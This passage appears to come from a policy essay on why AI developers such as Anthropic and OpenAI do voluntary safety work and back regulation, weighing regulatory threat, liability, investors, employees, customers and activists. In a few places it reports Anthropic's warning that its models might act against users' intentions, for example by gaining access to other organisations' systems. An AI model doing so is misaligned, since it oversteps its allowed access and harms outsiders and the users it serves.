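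This change is evidence against the idea that Anthropic mainly wanted relief from state laws. But it came after Democrats won Congress, and eleven days after Trahan rewrote the FRONTIER Act to preserve stricter state laws. Amodei may have changed his mind, or he may have stopped asking for a broad override because he saw that the new majority would not accept one.

The trade association CCIA still wants a single national standard. Its head, Matt Schruers, argued at an event in December that differing state rules were especially expensive for smaller businesses, according to Keith. At the same event, Doug Fiefia, the legislator behind the Utah bill that failed in February, objected to a three-year override because "three years is a lifetime in AI".

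### If the developers believe the danger is real

The simplest explanation is that the people running these companies think AI could cause a catastrophe. They care about harm to the public as well as profit, so they will accept a law that lowers profits if it reduces the danger enough. If so, they would ask for rules even when no law is likely, and would accept terms that hurt their own company more than its rivals.

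Amodei's record fits the prediction about timing. He cites his July 2023 Senate testimony as an early example of his support for regulation, and he called for it again in June 2026 under a president who opposed safety rules. OpenAI's record is more mixed. Altman urged the Senate in May 2023 to create a federal agency that would license powerful AI models, but in 2024 the company opposed California's SB 1047, arguing that such rules should be federal.

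Belief in the danger is hard to separate from commercial interest at Anthropic because Amodei's strategy combines them. He wants to start a "race to the top", in which rivals copy good safety practices to compete for employees and customers, and he writes that this works better if Anthropic is the leading company. Someone who accepts that argument can see higher sales as good for safety. He also describes stopping AI development as "infeasible and undesirable", a position that protects both his company and his strategy.

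### The charge of regulatory capture

David Sacks, formerly Trump's chief adviser on AI, thinks these appeals are self-interested. In October 2025 he accused Anthropic of a "sophisticated regulatory capture strategy based on fear-mongering", according to Freedom Bunker's *The Man Who Saw Through Anthropic Before The Rest Of The World* (2026). Regulatory capture means that rules or regulators come to serve the companies they are supposed to control. Sacks accepted loss of control and mass unemployment as legitimate worries, but thought Anthropic exaggerated them to win support for rules that would hurt startups.

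In August 2026 Sacks attacked a proposal for an industry regulator modelled on FINRA, which oversees American stockbrokers. He said that Amodei and Demis Hassabis of Google DeepMind were behind it, and that calling it self-regulation was a "fig leaf" for a new government agency. He called it a "DMV for AI", after the state offices where Americans queue for driving licences, and predicted that waiting for tests would let China win.

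Sacks's two objections need different evidence. A queue that delays every new model would be bad policy, but it would not be regulatory capture, because it would delay Anthropic's models too. To show capture, he would need evidence that established companies would pass the tests more easily or influence who ran them. Hot Air, a conservative opinion site, alleges that the likely auditors have financial and personal ties to Anthropic. That claim comes from an opponent, but whoever writes the law will have to decide who licenses and pays the auditors.

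Dave Karpf also worries about the companies' power, but he supports regulation, whereas Sacks wants fewer rules. In *Who Should Pace the Frontier?* (2026), Karpf observes that Anthropic was leading the race and preparing to sell shares when Amodei proposed to slow it down. He questions whether the industry should police itself. In his view, if Amodei's motives are suspect, the public should write the rules.

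Amodei acknowledged in September that his support for regulation had led to accusations of regulatory capture. His most substantial reply is his proposal, quoted by thezvi, that a company which follows the new law should still be liable for harm it causes by failing to take reasonable care. A company trying to capture its regulator would more likely ask for compliance to protect it from lawsuits.

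### Who would be exempt

The charge that Amodei's rules would crush small companies is weak if the rules don't apply to those companies. His June proposal covered only models above a computing threshold. Lawfare also reports that he repeatedly asks legislators to reduce the burden on young companies not working at the frontier.

Exempting small companies does not help one that hopes to join the leaders. Freedom Bunker reports that Brivael Le Pogam, co-founder of the AI video company Argil, argues that rules for the few companies able to afford "armies of lawyers" would let incumbents keep new competitors out. If audits cost $50 million a year, for example, a developer with $50 billion in revenue would spend 0.1% of it on them, while one with $500 million would spend 10%. Raising the next challenger's costs therefore remains a plausible motive for seeking rules, even though raising rivals'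 costs explains little about today's startups.

The proposed waiting period may have the opposite effect. Anthropic's own 14-day wait applies only to models that advance the frontier. If a law used the same condition, the leading developer would have to wait while its followers caught up. A 90-day wait could use up most of the lead, which is usually only a few months. If every developer had to wait for each new model, the rule would tend to preserve the developers' current ranking. The essay's general principle is not specific enough to show which effect a law would have.

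### What the proposals would cost their authors

Investors did not treat the November essay as bad news for Anthropic. *Anthropic stock soars Monday as CEO pushes for federal regulations* (Nitzberg, 2026) reports that the shares rose on the day it appeared. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* puts the increase at 5%, after an unstable first week of trading. That would be roughly $75 billion at the valuation of about $1.5 trillion given by Hot Air.

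Such a rise would follow if investors expected the law to be profitable for Anthropic, but also if they believed Congress would never pass it. The rise may also have been unrelated to the essay. Rivals' share prices would be more informative, as they were in Stango's study of credit cards. If investors expected the law to raise rivals' costs, those companies' shares should have fallen on the same news.

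The proposals would restrict Anthropic if they became law. Extending its wait from 14 days to between 60 and 90 would keep its best models out of some research for at least 46 more days each time. A government that could block training could also stop the company's main product from being made. OpenAI's proposal would restrict OpenAI less. The company suggests measuring capability partly by perplexity, which reflects how well a model predicts the next piece of text, and has promised to publish its own figures. But Diario TI reports that outsiders cannot verify those figures, and that OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, admits the measure is hard to compare between companies. Perplexity also doesn't capture improvements from step-by-step reasoning, so a model could become much more capable without approaching a limit defined by perplexity alone.

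### Essays and bills

Anthropic asked for less in the bill it took to lawmakers in October. CNA's *Anthropic quietly pitches its own AI safety Bill to US lawmakers* (2026) reports that the bill would let the government block a model's release or use only if the model posed a foreseeable and imminent risk of catastrophe. The bill's thresholds for casualties and damage match those in SB 53.

In his June essay, Amodei had wanted authorities to block models that failed to meet high safety standards. Under a standard like that, a developer that could not show its model was safe might have to hold it back. Under the bill, the government would have to show that a disaster was imminent. This difference matters most when a model's danger is uncertain, and Anthropic's own tests had become too ambiguous to prove either safety or danger. The FRONTIER Act, already before the House, contained a similar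 power over "imminent catastrophic risk", so in this respect Anthropic was asking for roughly what its most likely regulators had already proposed.

The narrower bill fits the explanation that companies support mild laws to avoid harsh ones, but Anthropic may have asked only for what it thought a Republican Congress would pass. Six weeks later, with Democrats preparing to take over, Amodei publicly asked for a power to block training too. Stanton (2026), in *Anthropic CEO names 5 principles for AI rules as Democrats eye oversight*, reports that the new majority could push a bill through despite a cool response from the White House. If Anthropic wants that power, it can now ask the incoming committee leaders to add it to the FRONTIER Act.

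OpenAI's requests are harder to reconcile. In August it asked California to make SB 53 stricter, although the June blueprint would have let a federal law override that statute. In September it asked for mandatory national rules. In November, when a federal law had become more likely, it proposed standards without a government enforcer. If OpenAI had wanted a law mainly to bind its rivals, it would have had more reason to name an enforcer then. The November proposal looks more like older preemptive self-regulation, in which an industry offers its own standards before legislators write theirs.

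## Motives other than the threat of regulation

Developers kept testing models and publishing safety frameworks through 2025, when a federal safety law looked unlikely. European and state rules explain part of this. But developers also have reasons for caution that don't depend on new laws. Victims can sue them, customers and employees can leave, and their founders may believe their own warnings about AI. If those reasons are strong enough, voluntary effort can continue even when the threat of regulation declines.

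### Lawsuits and insurance

Courts can make a developer pay for harm under laws much older than AI, as California is asking them to do in its suit against OpenAI. *Governmental Regulation and Self-Regulation* (Volden and Wiseman, 2012) models a company that chooses between a good and a bad product when the government has set a standard but cannot enforce it. Customers can't tell which product they are buying. Fear of a lawsuit is enough to make the company choose the good product if the penalty is large, bad products are likely to cause disasters, and the company cares a lot about future sales.

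Harm to individual chatbot users comes closest to meeting these conditions. The parents of Adam Raine, a 16-year-old who killed himself after months of conversations with ChatGPT, sued OpenAI in August 2025. The company introduced parental controls the next month. But in the same month, California's legislature passed a bill on companion chatbots and the Federal Trade Commission opened an inquiry into them, so OpenAI faced the prospect of new rules as well as the lawsuit.

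Liability is a weaker motive for preventing catastrophes, because a court cannot take more than a company has. If a developer worth $2 trillion caused $10 trillion of damage, it would pay at most a fifth of the cost. Victims of an engineered pandemic might also never trace it to a particular model. Lawsuits, like SB 53, give developers a reason to keep their written promises vague.

An insurer that had to pay for AI disasters could require tests and better security before selling a policy, whatever Congress did. It could also exclude such harm from its coverage. According to CBS News' *Anthropic's IPO filing lists 93 pages of risks*, Anthropic warned in the filing, published on 26 October 2026, that "no single insurer, and potentially the insurance industry in the aggregate", might have the capacity or expertise to cover a catastrophic AI incident.

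An uninsured developer has reason to be careful because its own money is at stake, but no insurer checks its work. Insurance is therefore more likely to sustain safeguards against losses that insurers can price, such as leaks of customer data, than against the disasters that frontier AI laws address.

### Customers and reliable products

Some safety work also improves the product. Anthropic told investors that its models might act against a user's intentions, for example by gaining access to other organisations' systems. Training that prevents this protects outsiders and gives the customer a tool that works as intended. Repairing a model after release is also expensive. The New Republic's *Anthropic's Customers Are Also Its Test Subjects* (2026) quotes Anthropic's warning that it might have to "withdraw, retrain, or modify deployed models at significant expense".

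Anthropic depends on its own models in the same way. It uses them to build later models, and it told investors that flaws passed from one model to the next could be hard to detect or fix, according to CBS News. Protecting model weights is also in the company's own interest, since they are its main product. Developers would probably do much of this work even if no government had ever considered regulating them.

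Customers have less reason to pay for safeguards that protect strangers. A bank that uses a model to write software gains nothing from a filter against biological weapons, and a biologist may find the same filter a nuisance. Malhotra mentions evidence that consumers look mainly at price and care little about corporate responsibility.

Customers also cannot reward care that they cannot see. In the basic model of political scientists Volden and Wiseman, which leaves out lawsuits and activists, a company whose choice is hidden always sells the bad product. They compare this with the securities that banks built out of loans before the 2008 financial crisis. American regulators had left much of the supervision to private credit-rating agencies, and banks could shop around for a good rating. AI developers that choose and pay their own safety auditors could do the same.

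Anthropic's sales suggest that business customers respond mostly to what a model can do. The number of these customers spending at least $100,000 a year rose from about 950 to more than 11,900 in the year to September 2026, according to The Indian Express' *What Anthropic’s IPO filing reveals about its soaring revenues* (2026). During that year, Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, evidently without driving many buyers away. In *Anthropic Files Its S-1*, thezvi attributed slower growth in the third quarter partly to models that users liked less than OpenAI's.

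A few very large buyers could still insist on stronger safeguards. Two customers provide about a fifth of Anthropic's revenue, and The New Republic reports that they are widely believed to be SpaceX and Microsoft. Neither is known to have made its purchases conditional on safeguards for third parties. SpaceX also owns xAI, a competing developer, so it would have mixed motives for asking Anthropic to slow down.

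### When the government is the customer

The US government is a customer as well as a possible regulator, and in 2026 it punished a developer for limiting how its model could be used. The Pentagon wanted to use Anthropic's Claude for any lawful purpose, but Anthropic refused to allow its use for mass surveillance of Americans or fully autonomous lethal weapons.

On 27 February, three days after Anthropic loosened its promise to pause, President Trump ordered every federal agency to stop using Anthropic's products. Defense Secretary Pete Hegseth designated the company a "supply chain risk", a label that officials had historically reserved for foreign adversaries. Mondaq's *Federal Court Rules Government's Anthropic Supply Chain Designation Was Unlawful Retaliation* (2026) adds that military contractors had to cut commercial ties with Anthropic, which also stood to lose a Pentagon contract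 worth up to $200 million. The contract's maximum value was less than 5% of Anthropic's 2025 sales, which CNA's *Anthropic points to AI dangers, soaring sales in IPO filing* puts at $4.6 billion, but losing business with contractors could have cost the company far more.

The threat of regulation is a poor explanation for Anthropic's refusal. The company could hardly hope to avert federal rules by defying an administration that opposed such rules. It might have had a later Democratic Congress in mind, but then it would have been accepting an immediate loss for a distant benefit. Conviction is a more natural explanation, as is the desire for a good reputation among employees and customers. These two motives are hard to separate because the dispute was so public.

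Two courts have reached different results. On 27 August Judge Rita Lin in California ruled that the government had illegally retaliated against Anthropic for criticising it. MeriTalk's *Federal Judge Rules DOD Anthropic Supply Risk Designation Is Illegal* quotes her finding that officials wanted "to make a public example out of Anthropic". She also pointed out that the government had kept discussing the use of Mythos for sensitive work. This suggests that a developer may have more room to refuse when officials badly want its models.

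On 25 September an appeals court in Washington voted two to one to uphold a separate designation, made under a different rule. The majority did not doubt the company's good intentions but held that the law turned "on what Anthropic does, not why Anthropic does it", according to ETV Bharat's *US Federal Court Says Pentagon Can Label Anthropic A Supply Chain Risk* (2026). The dissenting judge wrote that the law does not cover "a contractor's honest and upfront enforcement of restrictions", as Formosa Deportiva's *Federal appeals court upholds Pentagon designation of Anthropic as supply chain risk* reports. The ruling lets the Pentagon remove Claude and stop contractors from using it in Pentagon work, but other agencies may still buy it.

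Developers that sell to the military can now estimate what a restriction on use might cost them. Anthropic's restraint led to government action instead of preventing it, and CNA reports that the company told investors its public positions on safety could bring "political backlash, or disproportionate regulatory action". An administration that favours light regulation can therefore weaken voluntary effort more than an indifferent one.

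### Investors

A disaster could destroy the value of a developer's shares, so its owners have a financial reason to want safe models. American law also requires companies that sell shares to the public to disclose their risks. Anthropic devoted 93 of the 335 pages in its filing to risks, compared with 38 of more than 250 in SpaceX's, according to Boston 25 News' *Risks spelled out for Anthropic investors include blowback from runaway AI*.

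Disclosing a risk does not reduce it. In *Anthropic’s IPO filing spends 69,800 words on AI’s risks to investors*, Chakravorti (2026) complains that Anthropic wrote little about the risks to people who aren't investors. Investors can limit their risk by owning shares in many other companies, but people who might die in an AI catastrophe have no comparable protection.

Wang and Soni (2026), in *Anthropic warns AI may pose ‘existential risks to humanity’ in IPO filing*, report that Anthropic's draft filing called the returns on safety spending unclear but expressed a belief that "the market will reward" trustworthy systems. The draft also described a "continuous and overlapping cadence" of new models as part of staying at the frontier. A long delay would interrupt that cadence.

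Sharma (2026), in *Anthropic's IPO filing raises a costly question*, asks who could make the company miss a revenue target for the sake of safety. He suggests that boards calculate the cost of a 90-day delay before they approve any launch. Figures quoted by thezvi allow a rough version of this calculation for Anthropic. It owes about $450 billion for cloud computing over seven to ten years, most of which it cannot cancel. That is between $11 billion and $16 billion a quarter if spread evenly. It had about $132 billion in cash and short-term investments at the end of June, and its share sale in November raised about $79 billion more. Anthropic could therefore pay its computing bills through a 90-day delay even without revenue, and it would still have revenue from its existing models.

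Anthropic's ordinary shareholders have little power to demand or prevent a delay in releases. The founders hold a single share that carries 50.1% of the votes on normal matters, and the Long-Term Benefit Trust elects most of the board. Sharma explains that outside investors can enforce the trust's terms in court only if they hold at least 10% of certain voting shares for a year and throughout the case. This arrangement protects the founders from investors who want faster releases, but it makes safety depend heavily on the founders.

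Investors have so far tolerated Anthropic's caution. The shares rose more than 34% on their first day of trading, 19 November, although Amodei had called for slower progress in September. But investors may not have expected him to sacrifice much. thezvi read the filing as playing down the company's willingness to make sacrifices for safety and as making a slowdown conditional on the whole industry taking part. That reading was at least partly wrong, because Anthropic announced its six-week training delay unilaterally, eleven days after the shares began trading.

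### Employees

Frontier research depends on people who are hard to replace. According to thezvi, Anthropic had about 5,300 employees in September 2026 and more than $6.6 million in yearly revenue per employee. A company could fall behind if the researchers most worried about safety leave for a more careful rival, so it has a reason to listen to them.

Many employees asked for more caution in 2026. "Pacing the Frontier", an employees' letter published in July, had over 1,100 signatories at launch. Amodei gave his September essay almost the same title, though that alone doesn't show that the letter changed his mind. Wang and Soni report that Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at Anthropic, put the chance that AI could kill humans within a decade at more than 10%, and that his former colleague Jacob Coxon had expressed a similar fear. Coxon resigned in September.

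Employees may be better than customers or investors at sustaining effort that the public never sees, because they know how long a test took and whether managers ignored its results. They are less able to direct the company's resources. Anthropic used about 6% of its AI research computing power for safety work in a sample week in July, according to a company figure cited by Wang and Soni. One week can't show a trend, but in that week even a developer with many worried employees used most of its research computing power for other work.

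Resignation is also a threat that an employee can use only once. If the most cautious people leave, those who remain may press less hard, and most of them will own shares that could lose value in a long delay.

### The founders' beliefs

On the day Anthropic's shares began trading, Amodei promised to take as long as necessary to be confident that its models were safe. "We will not bend to either business or political pressure," he wrote, according to Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO*. A company gives up nothing by making such a promise, so the sacrifices it does make are better evidence of its conviction.

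The refusal to give way to the Pentagon and the training delay are two such acts. According to the Indian Express, Anthropic disclosed in October that it had delayed training a powerful new model over security concerns. If this was the delay that Amodei announced on 30 November, the company had decided on it at least a week before the midterm elections, so the Democrats' victory cannot have caused it. But Anthropic may have been describing an earlier pause.

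Other evidence suggests that there are limits to how far the founders' beliefs guide the company. Anthropic released a new Opus model ten days after Amodei's September essay. Long before it loosened its promise to pause, it had also dropped a 2023 promise to define its fourth safety level by the time a model reached the third. Obsolete's *Anthropic is Quietly Backpedalling on its Safety Commitments* reported in May 2025 that Anthropic had released Claude Opus 4 under third-level protections without keeping that promise.

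Anthropic replied that an October 2024 revision had changed how the levels worked, and that its policy did contain capability thresholds for the fourth level. Obsolete answered that the detailed warning-sign tests promised in 2023 were still missing. If Anthropic's date is right, the promise weakened while Biden was still president, so the federal retreat did not cause the change.

Conviction seems to sustain restraint best when restraint doesn't threaten the company's place among the leaders. Amodei's "race to the top" strategy gives him a reason to avoid any sacrifice that would make Anthropic lose that place. One founder's beliefs also can't protect the public from a rival who doesn't share them.

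### Activists in place of a regulator

Activists can pressure a company directly when a government will not act. Egorov and Harstad model a firm, a regulator and a group of activists. At any moment, the firm can adopt a permanent reform, or the regulator can impose one at a higher cost to both. The activists can start a boycott, which harms the firm but is expensive for them to keep up.

With only a firm and a regulator, each has a reason to wait. The regulator would rather the firm reformed by itself, and the firm will do so only if it thinks the regulator is about to lose patience. In the outcome that Egorov and Harstad derive, both act at unpredictable times. The firm reforms voluntarily at a yearly rate of

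r(s − q)/q,

where r is the interest rate, s is the yearly benefit of the reform to the regulator and q is the regulator's yearly cost of supervising an imposed reform. Without a regulator, the firm acts to avoid a boycott, and its yearly rate before one begins is

rg/(b − g),

where b is the yearly benefit of the reform to the activists and g is what they gain from launching a boycott, in publicity or new members, expressed as a yearly sum. The table applies both formulas with an interest rate of 5%. The other figures are illustrative.

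| Who puts pressure on the firm | Assumption | Yearly rate of voluntary reform |
|---|---|---|
| Efficient regulator | Supervision costs a third of the benefit | 10% |
| Clumsy regulator | Supervision costs two thirds of the benefit | 2.5% |
| Activists with much to gain | Launching is worth two thirds of the reform | 10% |
| Activists with less to gain | Launching is worth half of the reform | 5% |
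| Activists who lose by launching | Launching costs more than it brings in | 0% |

Activists with enough to gain can fully replace an efficient regulator in this example, and even the less motivated group does better than an inefficient one. So a weaker threat of regulation need not reduce voluntary effort. But if activists would lose more than they gain by launching a boycott, then in the outcome Egorov and Harstad emphasise, they don't launch one and the firm does nothing.

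When a firm faces both activists and a regulator, a boycott only hastens public regulation and does not change how quickly the firm reforms. Boycotts become rarer and shorter as the regulator becomes more active. Private pressure should therefore grow when a government withdraws, which would partly hide the effect of the weaker regulatory threat on companies' behaviour.

Activists have forced a company to change its plans without government support. In 1995 Greenpeace organised a boycott of Shell over its plan to sink the Brent Spar, an old oil storage tank, in the Atlantic. Governments supported the plan, but Shell gave in after its sales at German filling stations fell by as much as 40%. Nestlé, by contrast, resisted boycotts over its marketing of infant formula for years, until regulators in many places stepped in. LSE USAPP blog's *Boycotts are more likely to be effective in industries*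 (2018) attributes the difference to competition, because drivers could easily buy similar petrol elsewhere, while Nestlé dominated its markets.

AI has features of both cases. A person can switch chatbots in minutes, but only a few companies make the most capable models, and businesses that have built their software around one model cannot switch as easily. Individual users may be worth more to an AI company than their subscription fees. Anthropic calls them a "powerful top-of-funnel engine", according to The New Republic, because people who like Claude persuade their employers to buy it. The company could therefore lose business customers later as a result of a consumer boycott.

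The model also fits AI less well when a firm's pledge is revocable, because Egorov and Harstad, like Lyon and Maxwell, assume that a firm cannot undo its actions.

### Telling the motives apart

These motives are hard to separate from the threat of regulation because several of them partly depend on it. Boston 25 News reports that Anthropic told investors a serious incident at any frontier developer could cause "broad reputational damage to the AI industry" and "sweeping regulatory responses". A company that works to protect its reputation may therefore also be working to prevent regulation.

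Regulation can also strengthen lawsuits and staff pressure. A new safety statute gives courts a standard for judging whether a developer was careless, and SB 53's whistleblower protections make it safer for employees to oppose their managers. Government standards may influence customers too. Volden and Wiseman assume that a good product earns twice the price premium when the official standard is high, even though nobody enforces it. If that holds for AI, the federal retreat of 2025 also made customers less willing to pay for safety, and a study that treated customer demand as a separate motive would underestimate the effect of the threat of regulation.

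Researchers could look for changes that affect one motive at a time.

| Motive | Evidence that would point to it |
|---|---|
| Threat of regulation | Effort changes after an election decided on other issues, while lawsuits, sales and staffing stay the same |
| Liability | Developers add safeguards after a court rules against a competitor, including for uses that no pending bill covers |
| Insurance | Testing or security changes when a policy comes up for renewal |
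| Customers | Buyers who write safeguards into their contracts get stronger ones than the public does |
| Investors | Delays become shorter after a fall in the share price |
| Employees | Testing expands after resignations, most of all at companies that struggle to recruit |
| Activists | A developer changes course after users leave, in a place where no regulator is active |
| Conviction | A company keeps up expensive work that outsiders cannot see, or that a government punishes |

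Most of this evidence would have to come from the companies' own test records, insurance policies and sales contracts. The courts may provide a more public test. If a judge dismissed California's case against OpenAI while the FRONTIER Act advanced in Congress, the company would face less risk of liability and a greater threat of regulation. If it then spent less on containing its agents, liability would probably have been the stronger motive.
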